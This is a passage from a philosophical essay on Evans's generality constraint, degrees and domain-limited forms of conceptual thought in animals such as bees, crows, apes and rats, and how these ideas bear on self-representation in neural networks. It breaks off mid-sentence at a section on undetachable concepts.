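# Degrees and domains of conceptual generality, and partial self-awareness in neural networks

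## What the generality constraint says, and how it applies to thoughts about oneself

The generality constraint is a condition on conceptual thought that the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Roughly, anyone who can think that one thing has a certain property must also be able to think that other things have it, and that the original thing has other properties. Evans, and later Christopher Peacocke, used the condition to constrain theories of human thought. More recent philosophers, as Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, use it to test whether a creature has concepts at all. They have usually tested animals and infants, but the same test can be applied to a neural network. It needs more care when the thing represented is the thinker itself, because a creature can have a lot of information about itself without being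 able to think very much about itself.

### Thoughts as combinations of abilities

Evans observed that thinking that John is happy resembles thinking that Harry is happy in one way, and resembles thinking that John is sad in another. He explained this by treating a thought as a complex of abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy exercises an ability to think of John and an understanding of what it is to be happy, and can use each of these in other thoughts. Another explanation is that thoughts are like sentences in the head, with the same symbol for John in both thoughts about him, but Evans preferred not to commit himself to inner symbols.

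According to Evans's generality constraint, someone who can think that a is F, where a is an individual and F a property, must already have the concepts she needs to think that a is G, where G is any other property she understands. This wording covers only changes of property, but Clapp and Duhau point to a footnote in which Evans also covers changes of individual. There he places the thought that a is F where two series cross, one running through a is F, b is F and c is F, the other through a is F, a is G and a is H. The same applies to relations. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji.

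Having a subject in common is not enough for any of this. Elisabeth Camp, a philosopher who holds that conceptuality comes in degrees, gives the example of two photographs of John. They need not draw on any common ability, and the existence of one gives no reason to expect the other. Similarly, a tourist with a phrase book may have memorised one whole sentence for asking the way to the station and another for ordering a taxi to the museum, but still have no idea how to order a taxi to the station.

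A person may have an ability she never uses. For Peacocke, the constraint concerns conceptual capacity, so an outside obstacle, such as an injury that keeps someone from ever having a particular thought, does not count against her concepts, because she still understands each part of the thought. Clapp and Duhau identify a remaining difficulty. If an ability is a disposition, then someone able to think a thought would think it under certain conditions, and we need to specify which conditions count and how far they may differ from the actual world. If they could include any amount of teaching, the constraint would exclude almost nothing, since nearly anyone could then think nearly anything. The conditions should therefore remove an obstacle without supplying missing understanding, a distinction that is easier to draw for an injury than for a gap that was there from the start.

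Evans added a proviso exempting combinations in which the predicate doesn't suit the subject. For example, someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. Clapp and Duhau connect this proviso with what Gilbert Ryle called category mistakes.

Evans also had an argument for the constraint, beyond the intuitive pull of John and Harry. To understand the thought that a is F is to know what it would be for it to be true. He took this knowledge to result from two pieces of knowledge, an Idea of the object and a concept of the property, and at the most basic level the Idea of an object includes whatever sets it apart from every other object. Peacocke found the theory of identity behind this questionable. His own derivation, which Lievers reconstructs in *The Structure of Thoughts*, does without it. It starts from the principle that to have a concept is to know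 what it is for something to be its semantic value, that is, the object or property for which the concept stands. Now take a thinker who can think that a is F and who also has the concept b:

- Because she has F, she knows what it is for something to be the semantic value of F.
- Because she can think that a is F, she grasps the significance of joining a concept of an individual to F.
- Because she has b, she knows what it is for an object to be the semantic value of b.

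She needs nothing more in order to know what it is for "b is F" to be true, so she can think it.

Lievers objects that the account is so abstract that it treats perception as an afterthought, though the same abstraction lets it cover numbers and moments in time as well as people and tables. For anyone interested in partial generality, the weak point is the middle step, which assumes that a thinker grasps the significance of joining a concept to F once, for every case. A creature that had learned to join F to only some of its concepts would not satisfy that premise, and the derivation gives no reason to think such creatures don't exist. It shows at most that they lack concepts in Peacocke's sense.

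### Conceptual and nonconceptual representation

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) describes a representation as a part of a cognitive system (human, animal or artificial) that stands for something. A representation is conceptual if the system can recombine it with others to form new thoughts, using the same representation with the same meaning each time. A nonconceptual representation also stands for something, but the system cannot recombine it in this way.

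English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds of "r" and "l", so something in them must register which sound has just occurred. But, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts points out, a listener can do this without having any representation of the sound that they could use in deliberate thinking. Linguists similarly credit ordinary speakers with tacit knowledge of grammatical rules, even though most speakers have never met the terms used to state them. This knowledge is isolated from the speakers' other beliefs.

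Colour is more disputed. A person may see that two slightly different reds differ, yet have only one concept, red, for both. John McDowell replied that she does have a concept for each, "that shade". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) sets out his critics' answer that she often could not recognise the shade again even a moment later. If so, she can no longer pick out the shade once the sample is gone, and she has no concept of it to use in a new thought.

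How much counts as nonconceptual depends on what having a concept requires. On the weakest view, anything that can tell Fs from other things has a concept of F, which makes almost every representation conceptual. On the strongest view, a thinker must be able to justify and defend her judgments about what is F, which rules out animals and infants. The requirement that concepts be recombinable falls between these. Martínez reports that many theorists take meeting the generality constraint to be sufficient for having a concept, but Camp treats recombinability as only necessary.

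### The combination table and the self row

Evans's two crossing series can be drawn as a table. The rows are the individuals a thinker can represent, the columns are the properties, and each cell is one possible thought.

| | is happy | is in the kitchen | is wrong about the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John** | John is happy | John is in the kitchen | John is wrong about the date |
| **Harry** | Harry is happy | Harry is in the kitchen | Harry is wrong about the date |
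| **The thinker itself** | I am happy | I am in the kitchen | I am wrong about the date |

Six concepts give nine thoughts here. A hundred and fifty concepts, for a hundred individuals and fifty properties, would give five thousand thoughts, which leaves far less to learn than if each thought were learned separately.

The bottom row, the self row, contains the possible thoughts about the thinker itself, and the constraint as stated applies to it as to any other row. Someone who can think that she is happy, and who knows what it is to be wrong about the date, must be able to think that she is wrong about the date. She only has to entertain the thought, not believe it, so the cell counts as filled even if she dismisses the idea out of vanity.

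Imagine a creature that can think all six thoughts about John and Harry, and can think that it is happy and that it is in the kitchen, but can never think that it is itself wrong about the date. Nothing external prevents this thought, and the thought involves no category mistake. A strict reader of Evans will deny that the creature ever had the thought "I am happy", and will say that it had only some state that goes with being happy, much as the tourist had only a sentence about the station. A more lenient reader will grant it a concept of itself that it can use in some thoughts but not in others. The choice between these readings matters for neural networks because their self row may be only partly filled.

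The constraint also sets no minimum size for the table. A creature that could represent only itself would have a table with a single row, and it would satisfy the letter of the constraint if it could fill that row, because it could represent no other individual b to think of as happy. P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher of the generation before Evans, held a principle that excludes this case. On his view, a predicate goes together with a range of distinguishable individuals to which one could meaningfully apply it. He argued that a person can therefore ascribe mental states to herself only if she can ascribe them to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* compares this principle with Evans's constraint. Strawson went on to conclude that self-conscious beings must have knowledge of other minds. This is a much stronger claim, because someone can think that Harry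 is in pain without knowing that he is, or even that he has a mind.

### Representing oneself, and representing oneself as oneself

A self-representation is any internal state that carries information about the system itself, conceptual or not. This definition is broad enough to include tree rings, which carry information about the tree's age, though Martínez remarks that it is awkward to call them representations at all, since nothing in the tree reads them. Vision offers a better example. When a walker sees a wall ahead, her experience carries information about where she is in relation to the wall. On one view, though, the experience presents the wall as ahead without containing anything that stands for her. It would then be a self-representation with no place in any self row.

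A self-concept is a self-representation that the system can combine with many different properties, which it can also think of others as having.

Self-awareness is a system's capacity to represent itself as itself and to use that representation. The term implies nothing about felt experience. Bermúdez (2024), in *Self-Consciousness*, explains "as itself" with the story of Oedipus. Oedipus knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate. He was the slayer of Laius, so in a sense he knew something about himself, but he did not know that he himself would meet a terrible fate, and his behaviour changed only when he found that out. In terms of the table, Oedipus had two rows for one man. Strictly, then, a row belongs to a way of thinking of an individual. This fits Clapp and Duhau's correction to Evans, that his letters a and F have to stand for the parts of thoughts, not for the objects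 and properties those parts represent.

Using the word "I" does not prove that speakers realise they are talking about themselves, either. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a community in which everyone has the letter A printed on the inside of the wrist and a different letter on the chest. People use "A" to report their own actions and the chest letters to report everyone else's. Each use of "A" refers to its speaker, yet these people might be reporting on themselves exactly as they report on anyone else, without realising that the actions are their own. A program could likewise print "I" in the right places without realising that it is referring to itself.

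Philosophers disagree about whether self-awareness requires a self-concept. De Sá Pereira (2016), in *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference*, uses the generality constraint to argue that it does. Bermúdez finds more primitive forms of self-awareness in perception and bodily sensation. Besides the generality constraint, Evans set requirements for how thoughts about oneself arise and how they guide action (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought*).

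### Trained networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers that govern this arithmetic to improve the outputs. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller set of examples. Large language models are deep neural networks trained to produce text.

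If a network's activations carry information about how likely its own answer is to be right, that information is a self-representation. Whether it is part of a self-concept depends on what else the network can do with it, such as apply the same notion of reliability to another system, or combine its representation of itself with properties unrelated to answering questions. Fine-tuning brings back the problem of the outside obstacle. If a network begins to describe itself in a new way after fine-tuning, the training may have released an existing ability or created a new one.

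It would be unfair to hold a network to a standard that people do not meet. Clapp and Duhau note that if the constraint covers every admissible combination, it is doubtful that even normal humans satisfy it, and *The generality of particular thought* defends only a weaker version. Evans himself allowed that the constraint may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms", but he did not specify how close the approximation has to be.

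## Generality as a matter of degree

Evans allowed that our thoughts may only approximate the generality constraint. If so, one thinker could come closer to it than another by filling more cells of its combination table, by filling the same cells in a wider range of circumstances, or by grasping the thoughts in them more fully. Philosophers who think that conceptual thought comes in degrees have mostly discussed the first two, and a creature can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

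### One constraint or many

Clapp and Duhau read Evans's sentence as a template for many different claims. In each, a subject who has a certain sort of ability to entertain a thought has the same sort of ability to entertain a certain number of the thoughts that result from swapping its parts. Anyone who uses the constraint therefore has to decide what sort of ability it concerns, what it takes to entertain a thought, and which swaps the subject must manage.

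Each of these decisions can make the constraint easier or harder to meet. A subject might count as able to think that b is F if she would think it on seeing b being F, or only if she can think it whenever she likes. Entertaining a thought might require knowing what would make it true, or just recognizing that it is the kind of thing that could be true. She might have to manage all of the swaps, just one, or seven, to use an example from Clapp and Duhau.

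The decisions also affect one another. A philosopher who says "all" will want to shorten the list of swaps that count, whereas one who says "at least one" has no reason to. Making the strictest choice every time makes the constraint implausible even for humans, while making the most lenient choice every time means almost nothing could fail it. Clapp and Duhau conclude that the more plausible a version is, the less is likely to follow from it.

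Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of an inner language of thought, started from the premise that human thought is systematic, which is roughly the generality constraint. He inferred that the truth conditions of a thought depend on the contents of its parts. Clapp and Duhau reply that the premise is obviously true only if grasping a thought means something like recognising it as well formed, but the inference works only if grasping a thought means representing what would make it true. It is easy to make a similar mistake with a language model, because its readiness to accept a sentence as good English is weak evidence that it can think what the sentence says.

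### Camp's argument for degrees

Elisabeth Camp's *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009) makes the main case for treating conceptuality as a matter of degree. Many cognitive scientists use "concept" for any representational ability that a creature can systematically recombine with others, so insects may well have concepts. The most demanding philosophical view, on which a thinker must be able to defend her judgments, seems to require language. Camp argues for an intermediate notion, on which a creature must be able to recombine its representations, and to do so away from the situations they represent.

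Imagine a creature that thinks Harry is happy whenever it meets a happy Harry, and that John is sad whenever it meets a sad John. It has never met a sad Harry, but if it did, it would think Harry was sad. It can therefore recombine its representations, in the sense that the right stimulus would produce each combination. Camp calls this causal-counterfactual recombination. She regards such creatures as passive reactors, because they can think only about what present stimuli more or less directly indicate, or about what would immediately satisfy a present hunger or thirst. In full-blown recombination, the thinker itself produces the combination. Passive reactors lack stimulus-independence, the ability to think of something when nothing present prompts it.

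Evans's view that thoughts are exercises of a thinker's abilities gives this some support. If Harry's arrival starts all of a creature's thoughts about him and his departure stops them, the thoughts seem to be an effect Harry has on the creature rather than exercises of its ability to think about him.

Camp then has to show that stimulus-independence doesn't require language, since otherwise her middle position would be no different from the more demanding one. She appeals to instrumental reasoning. Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, quotes the definition that Camp later gave with Eli Shupe, in which the reasoner picks out a state of affairs that is neither desirable in itself nor yet actual, and aims to bring it about because it will help to achieve a goal. To do this, a creature has to represent something that is not the case and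 keep that representation separate from its representations of what is the case. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, for example, arrive at termite nests already carrying two kinds of stick, one for puncturing the ground and another for fishing out the termites. They seem to have thought about the nest when they picked up the sticks, without anything there prompting the thought.

An animal that reasons like this may still have little need to think about anything that doesn't serve its goals. People think about all sorts of things that serve no goal of theirs, in all sorts of places. Camp therefore concludes that thought is more fully conceptual when the thinker can entertain a wider range of thoughts in a wider range of situations.

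Someone content with the cognitive scientists' usage could accept all of this and still say that the passive reactor has concepts but uses them poorly. Danón mentions that the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn rejects the stimulus-independence requirement because he holds that having a concept doesn't depend on any particular mental ability. I do not think Camp's argument can persuade him, because it assumes that concepts have a purpose and that we should individuate them by what a thinker can do with them. Evans shared that assumption, so anyone who starts from his constraint has some reason to grant it.

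### Danón's four kinds of recombination

Danón divides each half of Camp's distinction in two, giving four kinds that differ in what an animal needs before it can combine its concepts of a and F.

| Kind of recombination | What the animal needs in order to think that a is F |
|---|---|
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | A present stimulus indicating that a is F here and now |
| Broad causal-counterfactual | A present stimulus indicating that a is F now, was or will be F, or is F somewhere else, which the animal has learnt or is born ready to read in that way |
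| Lean spontaneous | No such stimulus, but past experience of a being F, or an innate representation of it |
| Robust spontaneous | Neither a stimulus nor past experience nor an innate representation |

Danón's example of the narrow kind comes from Tex Sordahl's work on two shorebirds, the American avocet and the black-necked stilt. Birds with eggs attacked gulls, which eat eggs, more aggressively than birds with chicks did. Birds with chicks were more aggressive towards herons, which eat chicks. Birds that had lost their nests or broods did not react to predators. Danón suggests that the birds represent kinds of predator and attribute different dangers to them, but only when a predator is in view.

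As an example of the broad kind, she cites hens' responses to a cockerel's food call. Hens are more likely to approach a calling cockerel than a silent one, and more likely still if the call indicates a food they prefer, even when they can't see the food.

In her example of lean spontaneous recombination, great apes watched an experimenter hide frozen juice and a grape in two of three places. The apes preferred the juice, but it melted and became inedible within an hour. They went for the juice when they could choose after five minutes, and for the grape when they had to wait an hour. Nothing in view indicated where each food was or what state it was in, so the apes had to recall it.

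The robust kind is the hardest to establish, because an observer has to know what the animal has never experienced. Danón's main case is a female New Caledonian crow that needed a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. Her male companion had removed the hooked wire, leaving her a straight one. After several failed attempts, she bent it into a hook and got the food. She had no earlier training with pliant material. These crows make hooks in the wild by other methods, so an inherited skill may have helped her. But hand-reared rooks also bent wire into hooks, and rooks don't use tools in the wild.

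These examples differ in how strongly they support recombination. An avocet with a separate built-in response for each pairing of predator and nest contents would behave as Sordahl's birds did, without reusing any representation. Danón claims only that the findings are consistent with recombination. A better test would be to introduce an unfamiliar predator, let the birds learn in one setting that it eats eggs, and see whether they use this knowledge in other settings.

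With lean recombination, an animal can think that a is F only after it has experienced a being F, so it may be storing whole thoughts and recalling them later. To rule this out, we would need evidence that the stored thoughts share parts. The apes' choices provide some evidence, since they depended on what the apes had seen hidden, where, and how long ago.

### Two scales

Danón says that her kinds concern the conditions under which an animal can combine concepts, not how many concepts it can combine or which ones. This separation is useful, but the distinction between lean and robust recombination doesn't quite fit it. An animal capable only of lean recombination cannot, under any conditions, think a thought that goes beyond its experience and innate representations, and that is a limit on which thoughts it can have.

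Camp's formula ranks one thinker as more conceptual than another only if the first is ahead on range or stimulus-independence and behind on neither. Suppose one creature can fill every cell of a very large table, but each only when it is facing the relevant fact, while another has a table of just a few cells and can think any of the thoughts in it whenever it likes. The first has far more range but far less stimulus-independence, so the formula could rank them only if we knew how much range is worth how much independence.

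The scales are also easy to confuse in practice. Danón points out that an animal that thinks only on cue will never have a thought whose cue never appears. Someone who only counted the thoughts that seemed to occur would conclude that the animal lacked the concepts or couldn't combine them. The only way to find out whether that is true is to vary the circumstances before counting.

Danón deliberately leaves internal stimuli such as hunger out of her classification, and acknowledges that this makes it partial. But internal stimuli probably prompt many of the thoughts in the self row. A creature that can think that it is hungry only when it is hungry is tied to the stimulus much as the avocet is tied to the gull, unlike a creature that can think, on a full stomach, that it will be hungry tomorrow. So an animal might be spontaneous in its thoughts about tools and food but merely reactive in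 its thoughts about itself.

A language model may have some stimulus-independence as Danón words the condition, even though it computes nothing until it receives an input. Her condition concerns whether a present stimulus indicates that a is F, and a question about whether the model will fail at some task doesn't indicate that it will. But the question does combine the ideas of the model and failure for it, and nobody did the equivalent for the crow. A model that included its own likely failure in a plan without being asked about it would be better evidence of spontaneity.

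### Absurd combinations

How much of the table a thinker fills also depends on which cells we include. In 2004, Camp argued against Evans's exemption for combinations such as "Caesar is prime", on the grounds that absurd sentences still have consequences. If Caesar is a prime number, then some Roman general is a prime number, and Caesar is not the number four. Readers also use such consequences to interpret metaphors. To understand Macbeth's claim that life is a walking shadow, a reader has to combine the concepts of life and shadow and consider what would follow. Camp sees no good reason to deny that a sentence that can be used in reasoning this way could be true or false, so she treats "Caesar is prime" as an ordinary thought that is obviously false.

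Clapp and Duhau offer an opposing example. We know roughly what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true. "The health care bill passed Obama" is just as grammatical, but out of context we have no idea what would make it true. Camp could answer that some absurd sentences have richer consequences than others, and that is surely right. Her argument works well for the sentence about Caesar, because we know a lot about what follows from being prime, but less well for the one about the health care bill. How many absurd thoughts people can entertain therefore depends on whether entertaining a thought requires grasping its truth conditions or only some of its consequences.

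Anyone who still wants to exclude absurd combinations must explain what makes them absurd without appealing to what thinkers are able to think. Otherwise any gap in a creature's thinking could be reclassified as a category mistake, and the creature would satisfy the constraint however limited its thinking was. Clapp and Duhau raise this problem for Fodor, and it is just as serious for neural networks. If a network never represents itself as mistaken about the date, we can't excuse the gap by declaring, without a separate argument, that a network isn't the sort of thing that can be mistaken.

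### The honeybees and the lake

Some combinations are unlikely without being absurd. Camp's test case is an experiment by the biologist James Gould, who trained honeybees to collect food from a boat in the middle of a lake. A bee that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive, which indicates the food's direction and distance to other bees. When Gould's foragers danced to indicate the location on the lake, the other bees ignored them.

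On one reading, the bees in the hive combined their representations of nectar and of the middle of the lake into a thought, which they entertained but dismissed as implausible. On another reading, they couldn't combine the two representations, so the dance produced no thought. Camp finds the result ambiguous because the bees would stay in the hive on either reading.

Tautz, Zhang and colleagues (2004) made a similar observation in *Honeybee Odometry*, while studying how bees measure distance. They moved a feeder along a 580-metre route that crossed land, then water, then an island. The trained bees followed it over the water without difficulty and kept dancing vigorously for it at the hive. A few new recruits reached the feeder on land, but very few did on the water. Recruits reappeared at the island, where some were searching the shore shortly before the boat carrying the feeder arrived.

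Tautz and colleagues discuss four explanations. First, the dances might have indicated distance less precisely over water, but this seemed unlikely because the boat was large and the only object on the lake. Second, the recruits might have lacked help from experienced foragers, which sometimes help recruits find a feeder but gave no visible help on the water. Third, the recruits might have flown at a different height from the trained bees, misjudged the distance, and searched in the wrong place. Fourth, they might have known about the lake and declined to fly there. On the second and third explanations, the recruits may have set out for the lake and failed to find the food, in which case they neither rejected the thought nor failed to form it.

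In 2008 Margaret Wray, Thomas Seeley and colleagues challenged the finding, reporting that honeybees do not reject dances for implausible locations. If they are right, Camp's two readings explain something that doesn't happen. It still wouldn't follow that the bees think about nectar on a lake, since a bee could treat the dance as an instruction to fly a certain distance in a certain direction, without representing what is there.

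More recent work suggests that recruits do more than follow an instruction to fly a certain distance in a certain direction. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested recruits that had followed a dance and then started from somewhere other than the hive. Most eventually moved towards the food's true location, which the instruction alone would not have given them. Wang, Chen and Menzel (2025) later asked whether recruits also expect particular landmarks. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), displaced bees flew straighter and searched more efficiently where they found a familiar path than where there was none. Researchers still disagree about whether insects have maps in their heads, and have done so for decades according to Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*.

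If bees do combine the dance with a memory of the landscape, that would count as evidence of greater range, because they could represent a location in more than one way and for more than one purpose. It would not show that their thoughts are any more stimulus-independent. Danón places honeybees in her broad causal-counterfactual group because, as far as we know, a recruit thinks about food at a distant place it has not visited only when a dance prompts it to.

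### Is "some combinations" enough?

One could weaken the generality constraint instead of ranking creatures on a scale. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that invertebrates can meet every well-motivated version of the constraint. His own version requires only that a creature that can think that a is F could also think that a has some other property, and that some other individual is F. A creature either meets this requirement or doesn't, so it does not by itself make conceptuality a matter of degree. Carruthers also does not rank human thought highest, since he holds that distinctively human kinds of thinking contain "mere faux-thoughts" compared with those we share with other animals.

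Carruthers does not, however, credit creatures with concepts merely because they do something clever. The female Australian digger wasp builds a tower above the hole where she lays her eggs, and measures it against her own body. When the tower is three body lengths high, she starts the next part. Carruthers asks whether she has the concept of three body lengths, and introduces her as the sort of case that a requirement of genuine thinking might rule out. The wasp is also an example of self-representation without a self-concept. Something in her carries information about her own size, but we have no reason to believe that she can use it for anything except building.

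Imogen Dickie also defends a weak version of the constraint, after rejecting two arguments for a strong one. Her version refers to a reasonable range of other properties and individuals. "Reasonable" is a better word than "some" because a creature with just one alternative thought would not obviously pass. But we still have to decide what range is reasonable for a given creature.

Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, thinks that Carruthers's requirement for having concepts is too weak. He assumes, as Carruthers does, that a bee's mind consists largely of modules, specialised systems that each handle one kind of task in relative isolation. He imagines a bee with a module for recognising flowers, which represents green, yellow and red, and a module for navigating outside the hive, which represents only green and yellow. This bee can think that the hive is green or that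 it is yellow, but not that it is red, so it meets Carruthers's constraint but fails Evans's.

Aguilera Dreyse objects that a module with a few combinable parts and a fixed, inborn way of using them would also pass, even though nothing would show that the creature could use those parts in new thoughts outside their present roles. I find his second objection more serious for the gradualist. When the invented bee thinks that a flower is yellow and that the hive is yellow, it uses different modules, and so presumably different capacities. Evans's constraint was supposed to guarantee that both thoughts use the same capacity. Real bees raise a similar problem, because they navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell inside it. If they represent the hive in two unconnected ways, it is doubtful that they have one concept of it. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) concludes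 more generally that massively modular minds cannot satisfy the generality constraint at all.

Gradualists often reply that people don't satisfy the strict constraint either. This counts against requiring every combination, but it doesn't show that a handful is enough. Carruthers's better reply is that what matters is structure, meaning that a thought has parts and at least some of them appear in other thoughts. This answers part of the objection about inborn modules, because a representation can play the same role in two thoughts whether the creature learnt to use it or was born able to. It doesn't answer the objection about separate capacities, because if "yellow" is a different representation in each module, using both is not recombination, however similar their meanings.

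The gradualist can accept this and still keep the scale. At the bottom is a creature like the tourist, whose thoughts share no parts. A creature rises above the bottom when one representation, with one meaning, plays the same role in at least two of its thoughts. "Some combinations" is a reasonable test of whether a creature has risen that far, but a poor test of whether it has concepts in any fuller sense. The gradualist doesn't need it to do both, since she can say how far up the scale the creature is.

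To judge how general a creature's thought is, a researcher needs to know which combinations of its concepts are possible in the first place. Carruthers describes a bee that can think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and that the brood chamber is above the hive, but can't think that there is nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. He takes this to violate the strict constraint, but Clapp and Duhau disagree. If the bee uses separate systems of representation inside and outside the hive, each with its own grammar, the mixed thought may not be well formed in either, and the bee would not violate the constraint by failing to think it.

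That defence can easily cover creatures that can't recombine anything. Clapp and Duhau themselves describe a creature whose inner language is just a list of unstructured sentences. Because no sentence has parts to swap, the creature never fails to make a swap, so it meets one version of the constraint perfectly. We therefore can't use a creature's own repertoire to decide what we should expect it to think.

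The score of Aguilera Dreyse's invented bee depends on the same issue. If we draw one table with the hive and a flower as rows and three colours as columns, the bee fills five of the six cells. If we give each module its own table, the bee fills both tables completely, but each has only one row. Both counts are arithmetically correct, so to choose between them we need a reason for drawing the boundary between the modules that doesn't depend on which thoughts the bee happens to have.

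## Generality limited to a domain

A creature can fill half of its combination table in more than one way. Suppose the table's rows are ten companions and ten trees, and its columns are ten properties that could belong to either, such as being old or being sick. One creature fills a hundred of the two hundred cells, in no particular pattern. Another also fills a hundred, but it can combine five of the properties only with companions and the other five only with trees. It can think that any companion is sick and that any tree is old, but not that a companion is old.

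These two creatures have equal range on Camp's measure, but they differ in how they handle something new. If a stranger joins the group, the second creature can immediately think five thoughts about it, and an observer could predict which five. An observer couldn't make that prediction about the first creature, which simply has less generality than Evans demanded. The second has domain-restricted generality, meaning that it recombines concepts freely within a domain but not across the domain's boundary.

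### Islands of practical rationality

Susan Hurley argued in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) and *Making sense of animals* (2006) that an animal can act for reasons of its own without having full conceptual abilities. Conceptual abilities, in her sense, let a thinker take a piece of information apart, recombine the pieces, and draw inferences from them in any context. Many animals have a coarser ability to recombine goals and means. They can pursue one goal by several means and use one means for several goals, even if they can't recombine the parts of their thoughts. An animal may have this flexibility in one context and lack it in another with the same logical structure. Hurley calls the contexts where it is present "islands of practical rationality". She thinks an animal's use of information about itself can be limited in the same way.

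Experiments on rats show that an animal's behaviour can be flexible in some ways but not others. Rats learn to approach a place where food arrives and to press a lever for food. Researchers have separately changed what each behaviour achieves and how much the rats like the food.

| Change | Approaching the food place | Pressing the lever |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour no longer brings food | Continues | Declines |
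| The rat now associates the food with nausea | Declines at once | Declines only after the rat has met the food again |

Rats keep approaching the place where they get food even if doing so makes the experimenter withhold it. They are less likely to keep pressing a lever when pressing has that effect. But if the food is sugar that has made them ill, they immediately approach it less, yet keep pressing the lever for it until, as Hurley puts it, something reminds them that they no longer like it. Neither behaviour is simply more flexible than the other, because each responds to information that the other does not.

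Hurley's best example of generality limited to a domain is a hypothetical monkey. It sees that monkey A is dominant over monkey B and that B is dominant over C, and it infers that A is dominant over C, though it has never seen A and C together. It uses this conclusion in pursuing various goals. But when it learns that tree A has more fruit than tree B, and tree B more than tree C, it cannot infer that tree A has more than tree C. Evolution might have equipped it to make this kind of inference only where it was most useful. Hurley's argument needs such a monkey to be possible, but Hurley does not claim that any exists.

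Some evidence supports the example. Hurley notes that primates make transitive inferences about each other from a young age in the wild, but need intensive training to make them about other things in the laboratory. *Domain Specificity* (Khalidi, 2023) quotes the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who wrote that vervet monkeys seem to understand transitivity within the social group, but that comparable behaviour "does not readily emerge" towards other species or objects. The word "readily" matters because training a monkey to make these inferences about other things may only bring out an ability it already had, as fine-tuning may in a neural network.

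The monkey's limitation differs from that of the creature with companions and trees. The monkey may be perfectly able to think that tree A has more fruit than tree C when it can see both, but it can't infer this from two other thoughts. A creature could therefore be able to have every thought in its table and still reason well only within a limited domain, so it matters what a creature can do with its thoughts as well as which ones it can have.

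Sarah Boysen's work with a chimpanzee called Sheba comes closer to a real case. Sheba could point to either of two dishes of sweets. The sweets in the dish she chose went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the larger amount, well above chance. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already knew how to use, and Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to choosing the larger amount.

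Hurley suggests that the numerals gave Sheba a reason for acting that she lacked when looking at sweets. But perhaps she understood the rule throughout and couldn't stop herself pointing at the bigger pile. In that case the sweets were an outside obstacle, like the injury in Peacocke's discussion, and her understanding wasn't limited to numerals. Boysen later tested five chimpanzees on pairs with sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. Temptation should be stronger when only one dish holds sweets, yet three of the chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals, while the other two performed at chance. Hurley thinks this favours her reading, although she acknowledges that later work with mixed pairs had different results.

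### Objections to Hurley

If flexibility comes in degrees, one might say that an animal on one of Hurley's islands of practical rationality has rudimentary conceptual abilities. Denying that it has conceptual abilities would then be only a choice of words. Hurley is happy with either wording. On the alternative, her conclusion would be that animals without *full* conceptual abilities can act for reasons.

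The wording matters more for anyone who wants to call a representation conceptual in one domain but not in another. Hurley's preferred usage doesn't allow this, because under it an ability bound to one context is not conceptual even in that context. Her examples can support the idea of partly conceptual representation, but only if we adopt the usage she decided against.

Another objection, which Hurley credits to Alva Noë, is that people's reasoning is also limited to particular domains. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, because only those two could break it. Between 90 and 95 per cent of people choose the D alone or the D and the 3, and training in logic doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that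 people do much better when a rule of the same form requires anyone who takes a benefit to meet some condition, so that checking it means looking for cheats. They do badly again if the rule promises a benefit to anyone who meets the condition. By Hurley's standard, people don't seem to have conceptual abilities either.

She replies that people have the abilities but don't always exercise them, and that their use of language is evidence of this. This is plausible because someone who picks the wrong cards can usually follow an explanation of why the 7 matters. But the reply makes islands harder to establish in animals. A monkey that fails with fruit might also have an ability it isn't exercising, and it can't use language to show this. Its failure is good evidence that it lacks the ability only if experimenters have already tried to draw the ability out.

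In *Charting control-space*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with Hurley that there is a lot between reflexes and full intentional agency, but doubts that folk psychology, our everyday talk of beliefs, desires and reasons, is the right tool for describing it. If the main purpose of folk psychology is to help people understand each other, act together and assign responsibility, that purpose doesn't extend to other species. And if it describes the machinery of human minds badly, it will probably describe the minds of other species no better. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003), likewise notes that it is unsettled how far folk psychology is even meant to describe the causal organisation of the mind.

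Hurley answers that people have always lived and worked with animals and found it useful to interpret them, and that we want to understand other creatures even when doing so isn't useful. This gives us a reason to interpret animals, but it doesn't show that the interpretation puts the boundaries in the right places. Her own rats illustrate the problem. Hurley says that they knew "in some sense" that they didn't like the sugar before they encountered it again. Saying which behaviour responded to which change is more informative and doesn't use the notion of knowledge. The idea of islands can withstand Sterelny's objection if researchers can describe them in this way, as patterns in what an animal can and can't do.

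### Concepts that don't come apart

A gap in the combination table need not follow the boundary of any domain. Danón (2018), in *Undetachable Concepts in Non-Human Animals*, considers creatures that cannot separate one of their concepts from another. A concept F is undetachable from a concept a if the creature can make sense of F only in combination with a. This could happen in several ways:

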